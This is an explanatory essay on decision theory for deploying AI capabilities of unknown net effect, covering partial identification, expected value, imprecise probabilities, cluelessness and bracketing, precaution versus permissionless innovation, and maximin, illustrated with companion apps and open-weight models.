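# Deciding whether to deploy AI when it is unknown whether the effect is good or bad

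## What it means not to know the sign of an effect

Companies and governments sometimes have to decide whether to release an AI capability before anyone can tell whether it will make things better or worse. This differs from weighing a known benefit against a known harm, because the evidence doesn't show whether there is a net benefit. The problem is older than AI, and drug policy officials have argued for decades about measures that make drug use safer and might therefore encourage it. For such decisions, people have proposed acting on the best estimate, putting the burden of proof on one side, deploying to part of the population, or studying the effect before deciding.

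An AI companion is a chatbot that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. It may give company to someone who has none, but it may also take up time they would otherwise have spent trying to meet other people.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Publishing the parameters gives researchers and small firms a system they could not have built themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that it also makes safeguards easier to remove and lets people use the model where nobody monitors them.

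A dual-use capability is useful for both protection and attack. For example, an AI system that finds flaws in software helps both engineers who want to repair them and intruders who want to break in.

### Better or worse than what

The effect of deploying a capability is the difference between the world with it and the world without it. Its sign is positive if deployment makes things better overall than they would have been, and negative if it makes them worse. The world without deployment is the status quo, which may be neither good nor well understood. A lonely person without a companion app may stay lonely. Keeping a model's parameters secret also has consequences. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 paper, says that closed release of some models might hinder open science or concentrate power.

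Nobody can observe both what happens when an AI system is deployed and what would have happened without it. The economist Charles Manski (2026) makes this point about medical treatment in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*: a doctor who gives a patient one treatment cannot observe how that patient would have done on the other. Every claim about an effect therefore includes a guess, whether well founded or not, about something that did not happen.

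The status quo also changes. If people can already do something with other tools, or soon will be able to, a new tool changes less than its abilities suggest. Its marginal effect is the difference it makes beyond what those other tools allow. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, used this idea to build a framework for assessing the misuse of open models, and concluded that existing research was insufficient to determine how much risk such models add to older technology. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each open release with existing tools and proprietary models, and notes that most evaluations still do not do this systematically. The same comparison applies to benefits, though the usual phrase "marginal risk" tends to hide this. A model that only copies what is already cheap and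 available adds little harm and little benefit.

### Why the sign can be unknown

Sometimes everyone agrees on the mechanisms but still doesn't know whether their combined effect is good or bad. A higher dose of a drug fights the disease better and also causes more side effects. Manski (2025) observes in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* that trials usually compare only a few doses, so doctors lack direct evidence about the doses in between. They may be confident that a larger dose has both effects and still not know whether it leaves patients better off. To know that, they need to know how large each effect is and judge how bad the side effects are compared with the disease. The three AI cases above have the same structure, and identifying another benefit or danger does not settle any of them.

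An effect can also be good for some people and bad for others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment in Kenya that gave randomly chosen small-business owners access to an AI business assistant built on GPT-4. The researchers detected no average effect on revenues and profits. When they split the sample by prior performance, they found that owners who had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they seem to have differed in which advice they chose to act on.

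If those two figures are accurate and a percentage point counts the same for everyone, the average effect is positive when fewer than 60% of owners are weak performers and negative when more than 60% are. The sign therefore depends on who gets the assistant. The Kenyan pattern also does not carry over to other settings. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) cites several studies of professional workers in which AI helped the weaker performers most.

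Even for a single group, whether the effect is good or bad may depend on what one counts. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) gives a small example of a treatment decision. Treatment is worth 3 for each of the 10% of patients with a severe condition, 1 for each of the 30% at low risk, and −3 for each of the remaining 60%, whom it harms. Leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Before deciding, the doctor can gather diagnostic information at a cost.

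Without AI, the doctor gathers some information. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 per patient on average, and the information costs 0.244, leaving 0.120. Now suppose an AI system tells the doctor with certainty whether a patient has the severe condition. The doctor treats patients who have it. A patient who doesn't have it is either low-risk or would be harmed by treatment, and the second is twice as likely. Distinguishing these two groups is no longer worth the cost of the tests, so the doctor stops testing and treats neither group. The decisions are now worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.300 per patient on average, and the doctor spends nothing on information.

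| Average per patient | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the treatment decisions (gross) | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Cost of gathering information | 0.244 | 0 |
| Value after that cost (net) | 0.120 | 0.300 |

The net value more than doubles while the gross value falls by about 17.6%. The patients who do worse are those at low risk whom the old tests would have picked out for treatment. The advice is an improvement to a hospital that counts the doctor's effort but a change for the worse to one that looks only at how patients fare, even though both accept the same numbers in the table.

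Chen and colleagues study the gross figure because the effort is often a private burden that an outside evaluator cannot see. Their example proves that such a reversal is possible, but not how common it is. They also prove that, within the broad class of information costs they consider, it cannot happen when only two conditions are possible, whatever the payoffs. Making the advice more accurate does not always help, because wherever harmful advice of this kind exists, there is a way to improve it step by step that first lowers the gross value and only later raises it.

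The last reason the sign of an effect may be unknown is that the comparison needed to measure it may be missing. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had found in early 2025 that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI. It began a second experiment that August, again choosing at random which tasks could be done with AI. Programmers from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both margins of error ran from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some people. METR thinks AI probably did speed these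 programmers up, and by more than it estimated, but the tasks that would have shown this most clearly were missing from the data.

The sign of an effect can also be unclear because the available comparison is misleading. If lonely people are more likely to download a companion app, its users may be lonelier than non-users even if the app helps them.

### The range of possible effects

Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a population uses a companion app, and that a year later 60% of the users and 70% of the non-users are not lonely. The rate is 10 percentage points lower among users. But a decision about deployment depends on how the population would fare if everybody used the app and if nobody did, and these data only partly determine that.

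If everybody used the app, the present users would contribute 30 points to the percentage of people free of loneliness, since they are half the population and 60% of them are free of loneliness. No one has observed the present non-users with the app, so they could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, and the total would be between 30% and 80%. If nobody used the app, the present non-users would contribute 35 points and the present users anything from 0 to 50, so the total would be between 35% and 85%. The effect of the app is therefore between 30 − 85 = −55 points and 80 − 35 = +45 points.

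This is the range of possible effects, which contains every effect size that the data and credible assumptions leave open. Economists call it the identified set. In the example, the data narrow the range, which would otherwise run from −100 to +100, but they don't reveal the sign. Different figures wouldn't have revealed it either, because according to *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a range calculated this way, with no further assumptions, always includes zero. Surveying a million more people would not help. A larger sample would estimate the 60% and the 70% more precisely, but it still wouldn't show the same person both with and without the app.

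Assumptions can narrow the range. Suppose that, without the app, its users would have done no better than the non-users did. This is plausible if lonely people seek the app out. Then at most 70% of people would be free of loneliness if nobody used the app, and the bottom of the range rises from −55 to −40. Further assumptions would narrow the range more and might exclude zero, but fewer people would believe the result. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

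A randomised experiment is the strongest remedy because it assigns the app by chance, so loneliness does not affect who gets it. The experiment is reliable only if participants keep to their assigned condition and stay until the end. The result may not hold for a different population, or for a full release in which users influence one another.

Researchers rarely publish such ranges. *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) cites a survey by Locher and colleagues of more than 300 studies in leading journals. All the studies used a method that often cannot identify the average effect for the whole population without strong assumptions, and none applied the techniques that would have given a range for it. Manski attributes the lack of published ranges to incentives, because journals and the public reward definite answers. But a range that includes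 zero is still useful because it limits how bad or good the effect could be.

### Not knowing the odds

A range has no probabilities attached, unlike a gamble with known odds. If an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, the chance of drawing red is known to be 50%. If a second urn holds 100 balls in some unknown mixture of the two colours, one can list the possible outcomes but has no good ground for any particular probability. Manski calls this ambiguity, following the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg, who wrote about the distinction in 1961. Someone who says "it could go either way, so call it fifty-fifty" is treating the second urn as if it were the first. Some decision theorists think one should do that, or something close to it, and others object.

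In a simple numerical example, not deploying a capability is worth 0 per period, and deploying it to everyone is worth either +6 or −4 per period, but nobody knows which. The true value is the same in every period. A period might be a year, and the units can be any measure of welfare, after adding up the gains and losses of everyone affected. Effects are measured relative to the status quo, so the 0 does not imply that the status quo is harmless.

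One should deploy if the effect is +6 but not if it is −4. Neither option is best in both cases, so one can only look for a reasonable way to choose. The example is simpler than real decisions because it lists every possibility. Manski concedes that decision theory offers little help with possibilities that nobody has thought of.

Now suppose someone has good grounds for assigning a 40% probability to +6 and a 60% probability to −4. The average is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, so the best estimate of the effect is zero, even though deploying will either gain 6 or lose 4 in every period. In Kenya, the average may have concealed two real effects on different people at the same time, whereas here there is a single effect whose direction is unknown. In both cases, an estimate near zero is a poor reason to think that little is at stake. A capability known to do nothing would have the same best estimate,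 but the decision whether to deploy it would not matter.

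## The view that one should act on the best estimate

Someone who can put a probability on each outcome can calculate the expected value of deployment by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. The simple rule is to deploy if the expected value is above zero. In the example, if p is the probability that deployment is worth +6, full deployment has an expected value of 6p − 4(1 − p) per period, or 10p − 4. Not deploying is worth 0, so the break-even probability is 0.4. At a probability of 0.5, full deployment has an expected value of +1 per period, and at 0.35 it has an expected value of −0.5.

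The break-even point is below one half because the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. Under this rule, a decision-maker who puts the chance of the good outcome at 0.45 should deploy, for an expected gain of 0.5, even though they believe deployment will probably do harm.

### The case for expected value

Not deploying is also a choice, and it can mean giving up a benefit. If the true effect is +6, withholding the capability loses 6 in every period, although the people who miss out may never know it.

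The average already includes the risk of harm. At p = 0.5, the possible gain adds 0.5 × 6 = 3 and the possible harm subtracts 0.5 × 4 = 2. Someone who accepts these numbers and then refuses to deploy because harm is possible has counted the harm twice. They could answer that bad outcomes deserve extra weight, as supporters of maximin do when they judge each option by its worst outcome, but they would have to defend that claim separately.

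The rule tends to produce a net gain over many decisions. An organisation that faced a hundred unrelated choices like this one, each with an even chance of a good or bad effect, could expect to gain about 100 per period by deploying every time, with less than a 2% chance of an overall loss. This holds only if the probabilities are accurate.

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, also uses a series of bets to argue that a rational person must have a definite probability. The same argument applies to deployments. Suppose one capability is worth +6 if some hypothesis is true and −4 if it is false, and a second is worth −4 if the hypothesis is true and +6 if it is false. Deploying both yields +2 for certain. Someone who will say only that the hypothesis has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 puts the expected value of each capability between −1 and +3. They may turn down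 the first, later turn down the second, and so lose a certain gain. This could not happen with a single probability, because the two expected values would add up to 2 and at least one would be positive.

### Having only a range of probabilities

There may be no good reason to assign any single probability to the success of a new AI capability, as with the urn of unknown mixture. Suppose the evidence rules out a chance of success below 0.3 or above 0.6 but gives no reason to prefer any number in between. The expected value of full deployment then ranges from 10 × 0.3 − 4 = −1 to 10 × 0.6 − 4 = +2. Because it could be negative or positive, the rule cannot be used to decide whether to deploy.

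Philosophers describe such a state of belief with imprecise probabilities, a set of probabilities instead of a single one. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual extension of expected value to this case, under which one option is better than another only if no probability in the set makes it worse and at least one makes it better. With the range from 0.3 to 0.6, neither deploying nor holding back is better than the other, and either is permissible.

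The two options aren't equally good, though. If they were, any small bonus to one would settle the matter, but adding a certain 0.5 to the value of deployment makes the range −0.5 to +2.5, which still includes zero. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, gives an example from AI policy. Someone has weighed the arguments about whether a pause in AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely, and cannot say which. They give some weight to the opinion of the nearly 34,000 people who have signed an open letter in favour of a pause. A rise to 40,000 signatures would be a little more evidence for a pause, but it would be odd if that settled the question.

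One could take the midpoint of the range as the best estimate. The midpoint of 0.3 and 0.6 is 0.45, which gives an expected value of +0.5. DiGiovanni objects that the midpoint depends on how one sets up the problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that deployment does good only if two independent events both happen, each with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9. The probability of both is then between 0.09 and 0.81. The midpoint of that range is 0.45, so deployment looks worth +0.5. But one could equally take the midpoint for each event first, which is 0.6, and multiply to get 0.36, which makes deployment look worth −0.4. Both methods are even-handed about the unknown probabilities, but they lead to opposite decisions.

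One can also reply to Elga that a person with imprecise probabilities can compare whole plans and reject any plan that is worse than another on every probability in the set. Turning down both capabilities is such a plan, since deploying both yields 2 more whatever happens. So a person who has turned down the first must accept the second, even though the probabilities still don't settle whether the second is worth deploying on its own. Part of the dispute is whether a rational person may let an earlier decision count in this way.

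### Whether unknown effects cancel

A range that includes zero may be unusual for effects over the next year but normal for effects over a century.

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used this against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument. Many acts, even trivial ones, influence which people will later be born, and those people go on to affect others. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the total. If rightness depends on the total, nobody can tell whether even Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. But people plainly can tell, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

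Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), rejects the replies that the unknown effects fade away or cancel out. If someone stops to help an old woman across the road, both are slightly late for everything else that day and slightly delay other people. A delay of seconds can change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child does then follows partly from the help, and these effects grow with each generation.

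Large numbers of good and bad effects do not cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, independently of the others, the average distance of their sum from zero grows with the square root of their number. With 10,000 effects, that distance is about 80, much larger than a known benefit of 1.

Greaves thinks, however, that cases like the old woman pose no problem for someone who acts on expected value. Helping her might lead to a murderous dictator in the next century, but we should think it equally likely that not helping her would. These possibilities therefore cancel out in the expected value, no matter how large the actual effect turns out to be.

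This relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it leads to contradictions. If all one knows is that somebody will take a book from a shelf, the chance that it is red seems to be a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much less if they are all the colours there are. Greaves replies that a restricted version must be right, even if nobody has yet stated it, because medical statistics depends on something like it. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, concedes that the principle has no independent defence but argues that practical reasoning cannot do without it.

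In other cases, there are real arguments of different kinds on each side. Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bed nets against malaria. Saving a child's life affects the size of the population for decades, and there are reasons to think a larger population would be bad and reasons to think it would be good. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these reasons don't mirror each other, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse.

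Most decisions about AI are complex cases, in which one cannot assume that the opposing arguments cancel out, because they are not symmetrical. For example, one argument for releasing open model weights is that they help outside researchers, while one argument against is that they help people remove safeguards.

### Whether to follow a best guess anyway

Defenders of expected value can accept all this and still say that a careful guess is better than none. Professional and serious amateur forecasters give precise probabilities for political events in uncertain situations, and the good ones do much better than chance. They would have lost information by answering every hard question with a wide range of probabilities.

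DiGiovanni accepts the forecasting record but questions how far it extends. Nobody has checked forecasts about the distant future against results, so any judgement of how well the skill transfers to them is very uncertain. Small errors in several steps of a long causal chain can also make it unclear whether the total effect is good or bad, even when each step is fairly well understood. The fact that people can always name a number when they have to doesn't show that the number should guide the decision. If the expected consequences don't settle which of two options is better, one can choose between them on other moral grounds.

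DiGiovanni concedes that ranges have a similar weakness. If 0.45 is arbitrary, so are 0.3 and 0.6, and honest beliefs may have no exact limits at all. DiGiovanni claims only that a range is less arbitrary than a point.

Richard Yetter Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, replies that this confuses the question of how to arrive at a probability with the question of which probability the evidence best supports. The second question may have a precise answer even though there may be no method for finding it. Chappell points out that philosophers hold beliefs even though they have no method that reliably yields true conclusions about anything. Saying that a question is hard is also a much weaker claim than saying that no one could reasonably form a view on it. He thinks one should doubt any argument that implies nobody can say whether starting a nuclear war would be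 bad overall.

He adds that actions which look good in the short run are more likely than not to be good in the long run, though with many exceptions. Burch-Brown similarly argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if no one can trace the consequences of a single act.

A commenter on Chappell's essay asked why anyone should trust his judgement over that of an imaginary opponent who knows the same facts but thinks a nuclear war would leave humanity more peaceful in the end. Chappell answered that one has to judge which claim is more credible, and that no procedural rule can replace that judgement. This is a fair answer for nuclear war, since hardly anyone doubts that the effect would be bad, but it helps less with an AI capability about which informed people disagree. Chappell himself allows that the expected value is a judgement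 call when there are many considerations and no clear way to weigh them.

Greaves notes that decisions about going to war, raising taxes and having children all involve different kinds of reasons that nobody knows how to weigh against each other, yet most people make them without feeling paralysed. This somewhat supports acting on best guesses, but it also suggests doing so only for effects that someone will be able to check. A company that predicts what a release will do within a year can find out how often such predictions come true and adjust, but it can't do this for predictions about the next century.

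### Deciding on the effects one can judge

Kollin and colleagues propose a different response, bracketing, in which one sets aside the effects one is clueless about and decides on the rest. Their example, which uses invented values, is a choice between donating to buy malaria nets and donating to a charity that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise die, and the wish is worth 1 to an ill child. Future generations lose 100 if the world runs short of resources and gain 50 if it doesn't. The chance of a shortage is 0.3 if the money goes to wishes, but could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if it goes to nets, because the population may grow.

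Counting everyone, the wish is worth 6 and the nets are worth between −60 and +15, so neither is better. If we instead consider each beneficiary separately, the nets are better for the first child and the wish is better for the second, on every probability in the range. We cannot say which is better for future generations, so we leave them out of the comparison. The nets then provide a benefit of 10 against 1 for the wish, so the money should go to nets.

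This is the bottom-up form of bracketing, because one considers each beneficiary separately before adding up the results. It can go badly wrong, as in the following case, where nobody has any idea how likely event X is.

| | If X happens: value to persons 1, 2, 3 | If X does not happen: value to persons 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 (total 11) | 1, 0, 10 (total 11) |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 (total 20) | 0, 20, 0 (total 20) |

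Option B has the higher total whether or not X happens. But which option is better for person 2 depends on X, and the same is true of person 3, so bottom-up bracketing sets both aside. That leaves only person 1, who does better under A. The method therefore selects A, even though A is certain to be worse overall.

Top-down bracketing avoids this by starting with everyone. If the comparison is clear for the whole group, it settles the choice. If not, one looks for the largest groups for which it is clear and chooses the option that is better for all of them. If different options are better for different groups, the method gives no verdict. In the table, the comparison is clear for all three people together, so the method favours B. In the charity case, the largest such group consists of the two children, so the method favours the nets, as before. Kollin and colleagues prefer this form, but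 it could lead two regulators, each responsible for half of a population, to both choose A when a single regulator for everybody would choose B.

A more serious objection applies to both forms. They can rank options in a circle. Again nobody knows how likely X is:

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 if X happens | Person 2 if X does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
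| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

A ranks above B because the comparison for person 2 is unclear, so the effect on person 1 decides. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C ranks above A, because in either case person 2 gains more from C than person 1 loses. Someone who holds A could then lose value for nothing. Suppose they are offered a slightly worse version of A, then B if they refuse, then C if they refuse again. They expect that they would swap A for C at the last step, so they would take B at the step before. The slightly worse A still ranks above B, so they accept it, although they could have kept A by refusing every offer.

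Kollin and colleagues respond by comparing whole plans before any bracketing. They first discard every plan that is worse than another workable plan under all the probabilities, counting everyone. This rules out both accepting the worse version of A and keeping A to the end, because waiting for C is better whatever the chance of X. That leaves B and C, and bracketing then selects B. This prevents the loss, but it sometimes departs from what bracketing recommends for a single pair of options. They also admit that their version may not always recommend gathering information when it should, which matters for anyone who could study a capability before releasing it.

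### A deployment with a known benefit now and unknown effects later

Splitting the running example by who is affected shows how bracketing can change a deployment decision. Suppose that users of the capability gain 1 per period for certain, while later generations either gain 5 or lose 5. The total is then +6 or −4, as before. If the chance of the good outcome is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.6, the expected effect on later generations is between −2 and +1. Because the sign of that effect is unknown, bracketing leaves later generations out, and the capability is deployed because users gain 1. A decision-maker who acted on a best guess of 0.35 would hold it back.

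Other ranges give different results:

| Chance of the good outcome | Users | Later generations | Everyone | Bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | +1 | −2 to +1 | −1 to +2 | Deploy |
| 0.3 to 0.45 | +1 | −2 to −0.5 | −1 to +0.5 | No verdict |
| 0.3 to 0.35 | +1 | −2 to −1.5 | −1 to −0.5 | Do not deploy |

In the second row the effect on later generations is clearly bad, so one can no longer set it aside, and it conflicts with the users' gain. The verdict changes when the upper limit of the range falls to 0.5, so a decision-maker who uses bracketing still has to argue about numbers. Someone who thinks the limits of such a range are arbitrary has reason to be uneasy about a rule that approves a release when the upper limit is 0.51 but gives no verdict when it is 0.49.

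The main philosophical disagreement is whether the users' gain should be able to decide the matter at all. Against principles of this kind, the philosopher Brian Hedden has argued that when neither option is better for someone, the reasons on the two sides are not exactly balanced, so a small extra reason elsewhere need not decide between them. By that argument, a certain gain of 1 does not settle the choice when the later effects might be worth −2. Kollin and colleagues reply that Hedden assumes his conclusion, because their proposal is that an effect one cannot rank gives no reason for either option. Their case then rests mostly on the intuition that one should save the child from malaria. People who have that intuition may not feel the same way about a product launch, where the benefit is smaller and the company deciding is often the one that profits.

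How one divides up the beneficiaries also matters. The users are alive later too. The decision also partly determines who else will be alive, so "better for the same person" may not make sense for people not yet born. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead of people. This makes it easier to separate near effects from far ones, but it is hard to see why a region should matter morally apart from the people in it.

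## The views that put the burden of proof on one side

A decision-maker can keep to a default until somebody proves it wrong, instead of estimating a capability's effect. If the default is to hold the capability back, its developer has to prove that it is safe. If the default is to release it, anyone who wants to stop it has to prove that it does harm.

When it is unknown whether an AI system's effect is good or bad, the decision to deploy it usually depends on which side has to prove its case. The survey data on the invented companion app were consistent with any effect from −55 to +45 percentage points, so nobody could use them to prove that the app helps or that it harms. Even with a bigger survey, a regulator who requires proof of safety would keep the app off the market, and one who requires proof of harm would leave it on sale.

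Either default can lead to bad decisions even when reliable probabilities are available. Suppose proof means a probability of at least 95%. In the running example, someone who demands proof of benefit turns down a capability with a 90% chance of being worth +6, giving up an expected 5 per period. Someone who demands proof of harm releases a capability with only a 10% chance of being worth +6, at an expected loss of 3. People who defend a default therefore need a reason to treat one kind of mistake as worse than the other.

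### Holding back until there is proof of safety

The precautionary principle comes mainly from environmental policy and has a weak and a strong form. Governments adopted the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, agreeing that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. The weak form leaves open how much to do. Someone who acts on expected value can accept it, since they already take into account a harm that has only a 30% chance of happening.

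A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 went further. They wanted precautionary measures against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even if the causal links are not fully established, and they put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strictest versions of this strong form forbid the activity until its proponent has met that burden.

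Supporters argue that the developer knows the product best, profits from it and can pay for the tests, while many of the people exposed to it never agreed to take part. They also cite asbestos. Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warned about its dust in 1898, but Britain banned the last type only in 1999. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so many workers had already inhaled a fatal dose by the time the proof was overwhelming. A companion app that slowly changed how people make friends could pose a similar problem, because millions might be using it before anyone could measure the change.

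The warnings about asbestos proved correct, but a fair test would also count false alarms. In 2007, Steffen Foss Hansen and colleagues reviewed 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and judged only four to be genuine false alarms. This is some evidence for the precautionary side, though the science was still unsettled in several of the other cases. Their method also could not count products that the rules kept anyone from developing.

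### Releasing until there is proof of harm

The policy analyst Adam Thierer made the best-known case for the opposite default in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He thinks people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models, and anyone who wants to stop one should first make a compelling case that it will do serious harm. In his view, society can deal with problems after they appear, through liability suits, consumer protection law and changes in people's habits.

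Thierer argues that nobody can work out all the uses and dangers of a technology in advance, so people have to learn by trial and error, and a rule against trials prevents that learning. He adds that a policy based on worst-case scenarios will prevent the best outcomes. His main example is the internet, which American governments in the 1990s largely left to develop without requiring companies to get permission first.

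Remedies after the event work well when a victim can tell what caused the injury. They work less well when the harm is spread thinly or has many causes. A user who has become lonelier over two years of talking to a chatbot would find it very hard to prove in court that the chatbot was the cause. Someone injured by a criminal who used an open-weight model may have nobody to sue who could pay. A rule that allows release first and relies on compensation later may therefore leave these victims uncompensated.

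### Judging each option by its worst outcome

Maximin, a formal version of strong precaution, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the running example, the worst outcome is −4 for full deployment and −2 for deploying to half the population. Not deploying is worth 0 whatever happens, so a maximin decision-maker does not deploy.

The size of the possible gain doesn't affect the choice, which would be the same if full deployment were worth either +6,000 or −4. Probabilities don't affect it either, which appeals to people who think nobody can justify assigning any.

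Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that in a broad class of such problems a maximin decision-maker may ignore all the data, including the result of a trial, and keep the status quo.

Suppose a trial gives the right answer 99% of the time, and a company deploys if the trial looks good. If the true effect is +6, this plan is worth an average of 0.99 × 6 = 5.94 per period. If the true effect is −4, the company still deploys 1% of the time, so the plan is worth an average of 0.01 × −4 = −0.04. Ignoring the trial and not deploying is worth 0 in both cases, so its worst case is better. A maximin decision-maker therefore ignores the trial, and gives up an average of 5.94 if the effect is good to avoid an average loss of 0.04 if it is bad.

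The general proof has the same structure. In any state where deployment is no better than the status quo, no plan can do better than the status quo. No plan can therefore guarantee more than the status quo yields in the worst of those states. If the status quo yields at least that much in every other state, never deploying achieves this maximum guarantee without any need to look at the data. Running a trial first would be equally acceptable only if the trial could never mislead. The statistician Leonard Savage complained about this kind of pessimism in 1951, and Manski found a similar result for new treatments in 2004.

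A supporter of precaution might still say that ignoring the data is a coherent policy, and in one sense Montiel Olea and colleagues agree. They prove that when the data can leave the sign of the effect open, no decision rule in their setting is dominated, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. This holds for "never deploy", for "always deploy" and even for deploying only when the trial looks bad. Critics of either default therefore can't dismiss it on the ground that another rule is always better, and have to argue about which states matter most.

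### When doing nothing is also dangerous

So far we have measured every outcome in the example relative to the status quo, so not deploying is worth 0 by definition. Suppose we instead measure from present conditions, and that without the capability things may either stay as they are or get worse by 5 per period. Full deployment still leads to +6 or −4 on this scale. Nobody knows which of the four combinations is true.

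| Without deployment | With full deployment | Effect of deploying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | +6 |
| 0 | −4 | −4 |
| −5 | +6 | +11 |
| −5 | −4 | +1 |

The worst outcome is now −5 without deployment and −4 with it, so a maximin decision-maker deploys to everyone. Deploying to half the population would not be a safer compromise, because in the last row it leads to −4.5.

The theorem about keeping the status quo no longer applies, because the status quo is at its worst in states where deployment would be an improvement. But trial data are still useless to a maximin decision-maker. The best achievable outcome in the last row is −4, so no plan can guarantee more, and deploying to everyone guarantees −4 whatever a trial shows. A maximin decision-maker therefore releases the capability even after a bad trial, whereas in the earlier case they refused it even after a good one.

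Two people who both assume the worst can also disagree. Someone who looks only at the last column sees that deployment could make things worse by 4 while holding back has no effect, and decides to hold back, but this leaves out the dangers of doing nothing. Someone who looks at the first two columns includes those dangers and decides to deploy.

The result is also fragile, because it depends on comparing two extreme outcomes that, by assumption, nobody can estimate well. If the worst outcome without deployment were −3, maximin would again lead to no deployment. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both options could turn out arbitrarily badly, typically every rule satisfies maximin, so it offers no guidance.

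The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the same point about the strong precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids risky steps forbids every option, including doing nothing. A regulator who delays a new medicine protects patients from unknown side effects but leaves others without treatment. In the modified example, the principle forbids deployment because it might lead to −4 and forbids holding back because it might lead to −5. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They tend to notice vivid dangers and to feel a loss from the status quo more strongly than a gain they never had.

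Maximin at least gives an answer here, because it compares the two dangers. A supporter of the strong principle could also reply that regulators are more responsible for what they permit than for what would have happened anyway. This reply relies on a moral distinction between causing harm and allowing it. Many people accept that distinction for individuals, but it is harder to defend for a government that can prevent both outcomes.

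### Keeping precaution for catastrophes

A better reply is to limit precaution to harm that would be catastrophic or irreversible. Irreversible harm is included because waiting keeps a choice open. Sunstein himself supports a narrower principle of this kind. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used conditions from John Rawls to work out when such a principle would be reasonable. He argues that maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, makes sense if there are no reliable probabilities, if the decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and if the other options could lead to something unacceptable.

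The running example meets only the first condition. A gain of 6 matters, and a loss of 4 is bad but tolerable, so Gardiner's argument for maximin does not apply. It would apply to a feature that made laboratory software slightly more convenient but might help someone start a pandemic.

Gardiner adds that the catastrophe has to be realistic. Without this limit, anyone could block a release by inventing a disaster, or force one by inventing a disaster that only the new capability could prevent. But calling a disaster realistic requires a rough judgement of how likely it is, which supporters of maximin hoped to avoid. The narrower principle also fails to settle cases where either choice might lead to catastrophe. For example, releasing an AI system that finds software flaws might help someone shut down a power grid, but withholding it might leave in place the flaw that lets someone else do so.

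Thierer also accepts precaution for catastrophic and irreversible harms, so moderates on both sides agree about the extreme cases. They mainly disagree about harms such as loneliness or lost skills, which may be serious but are ones a society can survive and partly reverse. The case for putting the whole burden of proof on the developer is much weaker for these harms.

### Why deciders lean towards inaction

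People often favour the status quo for reasons that have little to do with safety. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status quo bias in decision making*, found that people stick with an existing option disproportionately often, both in experiments and in university staff's choices of health plans and retirement programmes. Other experimenters have found that people prefer to keep an option with unknown odds rather than exchange it for one with known odds, which suggests that they may hold on to the status quo even when it is the more uncertain choice.

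Blame adds to this. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, many participants said they would not vaccinate a child against a potentially fatal disease, even when the vaccine was less likely to kill the child than the disease was. Regulators are also easier to blame for approving a harmful product than for rejecting a useful one. The victims of a harmful product can be identified, and journalists can ask who signed the approval, but the people who would have benefited from a rejected product usually don't know who they are.

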